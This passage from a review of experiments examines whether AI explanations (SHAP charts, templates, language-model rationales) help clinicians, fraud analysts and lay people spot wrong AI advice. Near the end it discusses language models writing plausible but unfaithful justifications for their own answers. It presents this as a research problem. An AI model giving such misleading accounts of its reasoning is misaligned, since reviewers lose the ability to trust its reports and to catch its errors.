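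The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation was a list of the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group, not a SHAP chart. It gave a reason for the grouping but not for the dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible. A better explanation might have influenced them more, but this study couldn't have shown whether that was good either. The advice came from a real research system, with no deliberately unsafe doses mixed in, and there is no agreed right dose for sepsis to score the doctors against.

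### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

The same research group then tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice that the researchers had made up. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis, chose the two doses, saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

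The recommendations were safe for four of the patients and unsafe for two. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe advice, but that includes doctors who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the advice. Even 83% may be too optimistic for real work, where wrong doses are often less obvious. Doctors in the study also had no time pressure and no other patients waiting.

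Doctors can be influenced by an AI's recommended dose even when they refuse to let the AI give it. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Doctors changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Their final doses were still far from the unsafe recommendation, but a study that recorded only whether doctors stopped the AI from giving the dose would have missed this change.

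The screen showed four explanations with every recommendation:

- how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- how it expected a change of dose to affect the patient's risk of dying soon
- the five inputs that mattered most
- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most

None of the explanations used SHAP. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses gave usable data. Their gaze rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of these extra fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference was not significant, but the sample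 was too small to detect one reliably. The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

Doctors probably recognised a dangerous dose from their own training and didn't need to investigate why the AI had suggested it. That counts against the idea that reviewers catch errors by inspecting the AI's reasons. But the explanations for any given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they gave doctors no clue that the advice was wrong. Because every doctor also saw explanations for every patient, we can't tell whether the explanations raised the 83%, lowered it or made no difference.

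### A tool that ignored cancer emergencies

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022) included both SHAP bars and deliberately wrong advice. It tested CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The tool gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends admission above 1. The explanation consisted of SHAP bars and a scatter plot that placed the patient among all the patients in the training data, with their scores and outcomes. The plot also showed some of the model's past mistakes, such as patients who died after receiving a low score.

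In the study, 23 doctors, nurses and other professionals decided whether to admit ten invented patients. They judged the first five with the score alone and the next five with the explanation as well. One patient in each set needed admission because of cancer or its treatment, but the tool recommended discharge because its score reflects only the severity of COVID-19.

Fifteen of the 23 participants (65%) followed the wrong advice without the explanation, and 11 (48%) did with it. The explanation may not have caused this drop in over-reliance, because the two rates come from different patients and everyone saw the patients in the same order. One emergency may have been easier to spot, and a gap of four people could easily be chance.

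Both rates are high for professionals who were working with such patients at the time. When the tool was right, they made the correct decision almost 90% of the time. The SHAP chart could hardly have shown the mistakes directly, because it has no bar for an emergency that the model doesn't include, so participants had to know what the tool left out to catch them. After seeing the explanations, 13 of the 23 reported no better understanding of when and why the tool goes wrong, and 4 reported a worse one.

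Wysocki and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Their evidence is the median time that participants spent on each decision:

| | Followed the recommendation | Went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

With the explanation, people who agreed with the tool decided faster, even though they had more to read. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that the bars reassured them about a decision they had already made. People who disagreed with the tool took longer, which the researchers take as a sign that explanations can also make people think harder and so reduce automation bias.

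The times don't establish either effect. Participants never recorded a first answer, so nobody knows which decisions they had made before looking at the bars. The cases with explanations also came last, so practice or loss of interest could have affected the times. Nine participants finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes and spent less than six minutes on the ten patients combined. The faster agreement was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the slower disagreement was not (p = 0.17). Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but a proper test would record an answer both before and after the bars appear.

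### Errors measured in days

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, chose a task where they could measure how wrong each answer was. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They judged 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart: first unaided, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation.

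The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images and marked them with heatmaps and boxes. For example, it could show that a fetus was probably about 30 weeks old because a region of the image resembled one from a 30-week fetus. This is a different kind of information from SHAP bars, and none of the participants had used heatmaps for image analysis before.

| | Average error |
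|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The estimate made a large difference, but the explanation's further gain of 1.4 days was not significant. In some studies of annotated images, by contrast, explanations improved diagnosis. The changes published for each participant are compatible with an average effect from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so a useful benefit remains possible. Because everyone went through the stages in the same order, practice could account for some of any gain.

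The clinicians never did as well as the model, so they would have made smaller errors on average by copying it. Part of the reason is that sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring structures such as the head, and aren't trained to judge it by eye.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance case by case. They counted a response as over-reliance if the clinician moved towards an estimate less accurate than their own first answer, and as under-reliance if the clinician didn't move towards a more accurate one. About 66% of responses were appropriate with the estimate alone and 69% with the explanation, which was not a significant change. With the explanation, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

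In those figures, even a correct final answer can count as over-reliance. Suppose a fetus is 29 weeks old, the clinician first estimates 30 weeks and the model estimates 26. If the clinician then changes the estimate to 29, it is exactly right but counts as over-reliance, because the model's estimate was further from the truth than the clinician's first one. The measure does not take into account how far the clinician moved towards the model or where they ended up.

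### Which clinicians changed their decisions

The sonographers improved slightly on average, but they responded very differently to the explanation. Errors fell by up to 7.1 days for six of the ten participants and rose by up to 4.6 days for the other four.

One participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%, and made smaller errors. Another went from 97% to 69% and did worse, and said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Two others agreed with the model on every image at both stages, so an explanation of any quality could barely change how much they relied on it.

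Nicolson and colleagues tested whether age, clinical experience, earlier opinions of AI or other characteristics predicted who benefited from the explanations. None did, although with ten participants they could have detected only a very strong pattern. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them did tend to improve (the correlation between rated helpfulness and change in error was −0.74).

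In the two sepsis studies, by contrast, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice or how much they looked at the explanations. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a doctor may find an explanation useful when it gives a reason to reject the advice. A high rating would then go with better decisions and lower adherence.

Seniority mattered in some studies. In the blood-product experiment, the average weight of advice by rank was:

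| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

When the AI's result came without an explanation, faculty gave it less weight than any other group did. With the full explanation, they moved as far towards it as the residents did. Whether that was an improvement again depends on whether the advice was right. If faculty had good reasons to discount the system, the explanation led them to set aside their experience.

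The results by department show that trust can rise without much change in behaviour. Among surgical clinicians, the trust score rose from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the full explanation, but the weight of advice did not change significantly (0.48 to 0.58). In emergency departments, trust rose by a similar amount, from 24.5 to 31.4, but the weight of advice nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. A hospital that surveyed only trust would probably conclude that the explanations had affected both groups equally.

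In the simulated ward, junior and senior doctors did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice, but juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. After one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the advice to accepting it. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior staff only when a senior colleague is available.

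The 2023 prescribing study found no clear link between doctors' years of experience and how closely they followed the AI. Their attitudes to AI didn't predict it either, whereas in the data-labelling experiment described earlier, people with favourable attitudes corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. In the CORONET study, participants who knew less about treating these patients found the tool more helpful even without an explanation. That is reasonable if the tool's recommendations are better than their own judgement, but they are probably also the least able to notice when it misses an emergency.

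### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians generally say they want explanations. Before they used CORONET, 20 of the 23 participants wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain the model was. Uncertainty also drew the most "strongly agree" answers. CORONET showed the contributing features but gave no direct measure of uncertainty.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked 15 German heart specialists and other professionals to compare three explanations of the same prediction. The model had used seven blood measurements to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. The explanations were a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual examples and an Anchors rule, which states conditions under which the model almost always gives the same result. In this case, the rule used two of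 the measurements.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars and colours, which they could read quickly. Ten ranked the Anchors rule last, mostly because its two measurements seemed too few. "I already knew that," one internist objected. Eight wanted more than one kind of explanation, and one proposed showing the SHAP chart by default, with the counterfactual examples a click away.

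Participants did not always understand the chart they preferred without help. Seven were unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, such as the meaning of a SHAP value, until the interviewer explained it. Six misread the three counterfactual examples as measurements of one patient over time. Participants also asked for information that none of the explanations contained, including normal ranges for each measurement and how the values had changed. A steep rise may matter more to a cardiologist than a single high reading.

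Ten participants said the SHAP chart agreed with their clinical experience. One said that its longest bar, for a hormone that indicates strain on the heart, "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Checking for such agreement can be sensible, since a long bar for an irrelevant input would be a reason to doubt the model. But a clinician who looks for familiar reasons may also find them when the prediction is wrong. The interviews covered one patient and one prediction, so they can't show whether participants would have liked the chart less if the model had been wrong.

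### When eleven of twelve cardiologists approve

Developers often cite ratings like these as evidence that an explanation works. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects abnormal heartbeats. The system calculates SHAP values for each result, and a language model turns them into a short report. Twelve cardiologists read some of these reports, and 11 agreed that the reports increased trust in the model's prediction. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

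The cardiologists made no diagnoses in the survey, and no group saw the predictions without reports, so the survey can't show whether the reports made cardiologists more accurate. Khalid and colleagues describe the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation, but they also write that the explanations significantly enhance diagnostic confidence, which the survey didn't measure.

Asking people whether a report increases their trust is also different from measuring their trust with and without it. Wysocki and colleagues asked participants the same questions before and after showing them explanations and found no significant change in trust. Among the sonographers, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 once they had explanations, also not a significant change. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, although their accuracy did not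 improve significantly.

Even a real rise in trust would be good news only if the cardiologists had trusted the model too little before. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* also reports favourable ratings of SHAP explanations from five clinicians, with averages between 3.6 and 4.6 out of 5, but cautions against treating them as evidence of clinical benefit. A more useful test of the heartbeat system would include reports on heartbeats that the model had misclassified. The two example reports in the heartbeat paper explain a normal beat and an abnormal one, both of which the model classified correctly.

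## Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

A chart next to a wrong fraud score could make a reviewer doubt the score or believe it more readily. Few of the studies of fraud analysts and clinicians show which is more common, because they seldom reported how often people followed wrong advice. Some experiments with lay people did measure this, and others tested ideas about why an explanation might persuade people when it shouldn't.

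### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others judged 50 Amazon book reviews, and the rest answered 20 LSAT questions. In earlier experiments the AI had usually been much more accurate than the participants, who would have done best by copying it. For this study, the researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT). They also paid an extra bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

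One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For most of the review groups, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. The researchers found no software that could explain the LSAT answers well, so they prepared a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer. People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations never significantly improved results over showing the confidence score.

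On the beer reviews and the LSAT, that result was flat because explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a small rise in how often people followed its right recommendations could offset a much larger rise in how often they followed its wrong ones.

The Amazon reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people did about 5% better with highlights than with the confidence score alone. People found most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot, and everyone learned after each answer whether it was right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped relying on it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI,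 compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions. A fraud reviewer rarely gets such quick feedback, so the beer result may better reflect what would happen at a bank.

The finding of no overall gain is solid because it is based on three tasks and about 100 people in each group. The finding on over-reliance is less certain because every participant saw the same 8 beer reviews and 7 LSAT questions, and other AI mistakes might have been easier or harder to notice. In the reanalysis described earlier, Guo and colleagues also found that following the AI too often did very little harm to the LSAT participants' performance.

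Better explanations didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases from the reviews by hand. People rated these phrases more useful than the software's highlights (53% compared with 38% on the beer reviews), but seeing them didn't make people more accurate.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) found no such effect on over-reliance. Their 300 online participants predicted either whether a person had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. They worked alone, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and an Anchors rule, the kind of explanation that most of the German heart specialists ranked last. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the explanation made no significant difference to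 this, to their accuracy or to their confidence.

Each of the six groups had only 50 people, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one, so a modest rise in over-reliance could have gone unnoticed. The type of explanation may also matter. A rule such as "if the person has no earlier offences" restates a fact from the case, whereas the LSAT participants read an argument written to support the AI's answer.

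Explanations didn't improve decisions in either experiment. The results conflict on whether explanations increase over-reliance, so a bank should test for this risk rather than assume that adding a chart will cause it.

### Does any reason persuade?

One theory is that people respond to being given a reason and pay little attention to its content. It comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) report in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* that 60% agreed to a small request made without a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher gave an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed.

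*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) recounts that when the stakes were higher, empty reasons stopped working but informative ones still helped. If the same is true of fraud review, an empty reason should do the most harm on routine alerts that a reviewer clears without much thought.

Eiband and colleagues tested the idea by asking 30 people to use an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, but four of the ten who saw an empty explanation (the meal was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm") did, as did four of the ten who saw a real one.

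If explanations had no effect, a gap of four people between two groups of ten would still occur about 9% of the time. Whether the salad was wrong is also debatable, because the mother would accept it if avoiding it harmed the diet too much. So the experiment shows at most that an empty reason might make people more compliant. The real explanations also stated how certain the system was, and all four people in that group who chose the salad gave this as their reason.

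Empty explanations can satisfy people as much as useful ones, but they may not help. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people practised choosing the best age to start drawing a US state pension, then took a test without help. Those given useful explanations made smaller errors on the test than those given empty ones. The explanations appeared only after people had answered, so the study tested learning and couldn't measure over-reliance.

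Several experiments found that bad reasons put people off:

- Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but were not faithful to the model.
- In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people who reviewed videos agreed with the AI least when its explanations were poor, even where its answers were correct.
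- In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), people who were less comfortable with new technology agreed with the AI more often without an explanation than with either an empty or a meaningful one.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* also reports that explanations did not raise trust at any level of classifier accuracy, and that they lowered trust in the most accurate classifier. The fraud analysts were likewise no more confident when they saw random explanations with the score than when they saw the score alone.

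The results may be mixed because an empty sentence gives people nothing to disagree with, while a chart with random bars can look obviously wrong. If so, the theory explains little about SHAP charts, whose bars do have content.

### Reasons that match what people already believe

A reviewer may also take a familiar reason as confirmation that the advice is right. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, tested this with counsellors doing their normal work at a European public employment agency. Whenever someone registered as unemployed, an algorithm rated their risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. A counsellor saw this rating, kept or changed it, and then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six inputs with the largest SHAP values, while those at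 three others did not.

To find out what counsellors believed, the researchers looked for the inputs that best predicted their final assessments. Seven stood out, including age, a welfare payment and earlier long-term unemployment. The researchers then counted how many of these seven were among the six inputs with the largest SHAP values for each case. Their published estimates imply these average confidence ratings:

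| | None of the six matched | Four or more matched |
|---|---|---|
| Without SHAP | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| With SHAP | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that matching reasons raise confidence relative to other cases. The table shows that counsellors with SHAP were only 0.03 points more confident than those without it when the reasons matched, but 0.25 points less confident when nothing matched. Most of the effect therefore came from unfamiliar reasons lowering people's confidence, which may be what a designer wants if the model has picked up something irrelevant.

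The experiment has two other weaknesses. Counsellors made their assessments after seeing the algorithm's, so the seven inputs may partly reflect its output. The researchers also assigned whole job centres to the two groups, but their main statistical tests treated each assessment as independent. With only six centres, differences between them could make the result look more certain than it is. The researchers reply that the effect grew as more inputs matched, which differences between centres would not easily explain.

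The researchers didn't report whether the final assessments were right, so this experiment is evidence only about confidence. They worry about unequal treatment, because if two people have the same risk rating, the counsellor may give scarce help to the one whose explanation sounds more familiar.

In the laboratory experiment in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), people agreed with the AI about 91% of the time when the explanation matched their intuitions, and only 22% to 25% of the time when it conflicted with them. People who saw anonymised data, which gave them little intuition to go on, agreed 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the ordinary version.

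These large differences suggest that familiar reasons affect what people do as well as how they feel. But agreeing with advice isn't over-reliance in itself, and it's sensible to reject advice with strange-looking reasons if such reasons tend to accompany mistakes. The danger is in cases like the sofa payment, where the reasons are familiar but the score is wrong.

### Looking at the explanation instead of the evidence

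Reading the card may take some of a reviewer's limited time away from the case file. Eye tracking can test this directly. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when too many people are due to work. Sixteen hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing".

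| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions | 19% | 24% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan | 73% | 65% |
| Suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Both changes in viewing time were significant, but the changes in acceptance and confidence were not. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations may have reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But part of the shift occurred because the explanations added text to the part of the screen with the suggestions, and reading it left a smaller share of time for everything else. The average time on the plan also fell, from 124 to 104 seconds, but this difference was not significant.

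The results don't show that anyone missed an error, because the researchers didn't score decisions as right or wrong. A planner who knows why the system suggests a change may need less time to check it. With 16 people, the researchers could also have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

Like the second fraud study, it gives a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of over-reliance. People who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer of the suggestions.

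Bansal and colleagues' experiment hints at how explanations could lead to mistakes. For one book review, the AI wrongly predicted a positive opinion and highlighted a favourable sentence. A participant who stopped there would have missed the negative ending. In the sample of comments, 29 people said they had used the highlights to read faster, and only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Participants' over-reliance on the AI when judging beer reviews fits this account, although nobody tracked what they read. A SHAP chart could lead to similar mistakes in a bank if reviewers open only the parts of the file that the bars mention.

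### Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees

An explanation can't help reviewers catch an error if they don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) noticed this problem almost by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how important each input was, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

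To filter out careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers first thought hardly anyone had tried, but participants improved from 65.5% correct to 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion, and those who answered fastest were no less accurate. In every case with the hidden instruction, the task was the easiest in the set and the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer. The researchers concluded that people had seen no reason to read on.

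The response times support this. The 283 people in the analysis spent about half as long (54%) on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This finding is fairly firm because it rests on thousands of decisions and held for every type of explanation. The 87% is weaker evidence because the researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well.

Skipping the explanation saves time when the reviewer and the AI are both right, but if both are wrong, the explanation has no chance to help. Suppose an analyst already suspects the sofa payment because of the new phone. The model recommends a hold, and the analyst confirms it without reading the explanation. If the payment is legitimate, this would usually be counted as over-reliance, but the explanation did not cause it.

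People spent longer on the explanation when the AI disagreed with them, but this didn't make them good at telling right advice from wrong. They switched to the AI's answer in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations seemed especially persuasive for people without experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with experience switched 51% and 37% of the time.

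The odds of switching overall were also about five times as high with bar charts, and six and a half times as high with text, as with no explanation. This comparison is unreliable, though. The researchers collected the data without explanations in a first round, using AI suggestions they had scripted, and tested bar charts and text in a second round, using a real model and SHAP values. Differences in the suggestions or participants could account for some of the gap. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers chose their questions after seeing the data.

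### Belief in the AI's competence, and who feels responsible

The last theory is that an explanation changes how reviewers see the system. A reviewer who can follow the AI's reasons may come to see it as competent and to feel that the decision belongs to the AI. Either belief would make careful checking seem less necessary.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both ideas. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again, and about half of them also saw SHAP explanations. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make its advice wrong half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

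The researchers counted how often each person gave up a right first answer for the AI's wrong one, which is direct evidence of over-reliance. They then fitted a statistical model of how the ratings and the switches were related:

1. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent.
2. People who found it more transparent also rated it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome.
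3. People who gave higher ratings for competence or responsibility made more wrong switches.
4. Among people with similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer wrong switches.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people spot bad advice but also encourage them to trust the AI and leave the decision to it. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more wrong switches. They also corrected more of their own mistakes, but the ratings for competence and responsibility didn't explain that increase.

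Only the first step is clearly an effect of the explanations, because people were randomly assigned to see them or not. The other steps compare people who gave different ratings, and those people may differ in other ways. Someone who is generally deferential might both rate the AI highly and follow it more. Following the AI may also have led to the high ratings, since people filled in the questionnaire after making all their decisions. Someone who had switched to the AI's answer several times may have rated it as competent to justify those switches.

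The direct comparison between the two groups gives the theory little support. The correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was 0.105, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 14% of the time. The correlation between seeing explanations and rating the AI as competent was similarly weak (0.097). So the experiment shows that people who think highly of an AI tend to follow its mistakes, but it doesn't show that SHAP charts cause people to follow them.

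Other evidence suggests that explanations can raise trust in an unreliable system. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used such a system for a task whose answers they could hardly judge themselves. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust significantly higher than those who saw only the prediction. Fraud review can be similar, because an analyst may not learn for weeks whether a payment was fraudulent. Until then, the reasons on the card are easier to judge than the score.

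## Written reasons and language model rationales

The sofa card shows the reasons for the recommendation both as bars and as a sentence, and a busy reviewer may read only the sentence. Some software writes such sentences from a template, and some has a language model write them from the SHAP values. A language model can also make the recommendation itself and write reasons for it without using SHAP values.

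### Turning bars into sentences

A template is a sentence with gaps. The software sorts the bars by length, keeps the longest few and fills in their names and numbers. With the template "[Input] raised the score by [bar] points compared with the average payment", the sofa card would read "New device raised the score by 25 points compared with the average payment." A developer only has to check this wording once because every card uses it, but any misleading wording will also appear on every card.

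A language model receives the same list of inputs and bars, with instructions on length and tone. It can group related inputs and write for a particular reader, but its wording changes from case to case, so nobody can check it in advance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Explingo, in which one language model writes a text from the SHAP values and a second grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The texts did particularly well on accuracy and completeness. But accuracy here means matching the SHAP values, so a text can get full marks when the fraud score is wrong.

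People tend to like these texts. Marusich and colleagues also describe a similar system, XAIStories. General users found its text more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Their understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve a lot, but they did not agree with the AI any more or less often.

Well-written explanations aren't necessarily useful. Lukassen and colleagues tested written SHAP explanations with language models and found that they didn't improve accuracy, even though the explanations had scored well for quality in earlier work. The researchers think the gap between quality and usefulness could be larger with people, because people are usually more easily swayed by fluent text.

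### What a sentence can add

Suppose a language model receives "score 65, new device +25, large amount +20" and writes this:

> This is probably fraud, because the phone is new and the amount is far above the customer's usual spending.

The sentence sounds like a summary of the chart, but it makes three claims that the SHAP values don't support:

- **A certainty.** "Probably fraud" treats the 65 as a probability, but it is only a position on a scale of risk.
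- **A cause.** "Because" could mean that the new phone moved the model's score, which is true, or that it is a reason to believe a thief made the payment. The bars only support the first meaning.
- **A comparison.** The bars compare this payment's score with the average payment's, so they contain nothing about the customer's own habits. Someone who furnishes flats for a living could get the same +20. The sentence on the original sofa card has this fault too, unless the model has an input for past purchases.

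A more accurate version would be "This payment scored 45 points above average, of which SHAP attributes 25 to the new device and 20 to the large amount." This still leaves out that 30 of the 45 points appear only when a new device and a large amount occur together.

A template can mislead even when all its sentences are correct. Rago, Palfi and colleagues wrote explanations for QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024). They used Occlusion-1, a method that sets one input at a time to a healthy patient's value and records how much the risk changes. For an invented 65-year-old woman with a risk of 31.9%, the text stated that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%", age by 28.743% and indigestion by 22.111%. With the other three inputs, the changes add up to about 108 percentage points,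 more than three times her total risk. As in the sofa example, the inputs interact, so removing them one at a time counts part of the risk more than once.

The percentages are also ambiguous. "Increased by 30.793%" means an increase of 30.793 percentage points, but a reader could take it to mean "made about a third higher". Because the estimated risk without the difficulty swallowing would be about 1%, that reader would badly underestimate how much the symptom mattered.

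Rago and colleagues chose not to write a text version of SHAP. They argued that a full account would be too complicated for most users and that a simplified one might not represent SHAP fairly.

### The same numbers as a chart and as text

In two studies, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students read about invented patients. Everyone saw SHAP charts and also saw Occlusion-1 explanations, either as a chart or as text. The Occlusion-1 chart and text contained the same numbers, so comparing them is a fair test of format.

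| Self-rated understanding (out of 10) | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Members of the public rated their understanding significantly higher with the text than with the other format, while students rated the two about equally. Format made no significant difference to trust in either group. Both groups also rated their understanding higher with the text than with the SHAP chart, but those two explanations differ in method as well as format.

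Rago and colleagues then tested understanding by asking participants to pick the correct meaning of an input's percentage from four descriptions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the published odds imply success rates of about 24% to 39%. Medical students did better than chance on Occlusion-1, but no other result was clearly above guessing. The researchers combined the chart and text versions for this test, so it can't show whether text improved people's understanding or only their impression that they understood. Participants made no decisions about the patients, so the study contains no evidence on reliance.

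### When a language model justifies its own answer

Readers can check a language model's description of a SHAP explanation against the bars in the SHAP chart, but they may have nothing to check against when the model explains its own recommendation. For example, Marusich and colleagues gave GPT-4o a student's details and told it to answer "pass" or "fail" first and then explain. The explanation might cite the student's five to ten hours of weekly study when a different detail, such as the parents' education, had made the difference.

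*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness, which readers could easily mistake for it. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them reach their goal. A language model's training makes it good at producing plausible text, which can give people unjustified confidence if the text isn't also faithful. One way to test a stated reason, as with a SHAP bar, is to change the detail it cites in the input and see whether the answer changes.

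An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If the rationale for a logic question is that an answer contradicts the second paragraph, the reader can check that paragraph, regardless of how the model reached its answer. A fraud reviewer can check less, because the card doesn't include the facts that would settle the sofa case.

### Plain reasons and persuasive ones

Marusich and colleagues tested whether the wording of language model rationales matters. Their 320 online participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to make people less likely to skip it.

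The researchers predicted that more persuasive wording would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more when it gave explanations, and neutral explanations had the clearest effect. Agreement was somewhat lower with the extreme versions, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

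The extra agreement didn't improve accuracy because much of it was with wrong predictions. Every group followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the gap was wider without an explanation. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but it fits what Bansal and colleagues found with beer reviews and LSAT questions.

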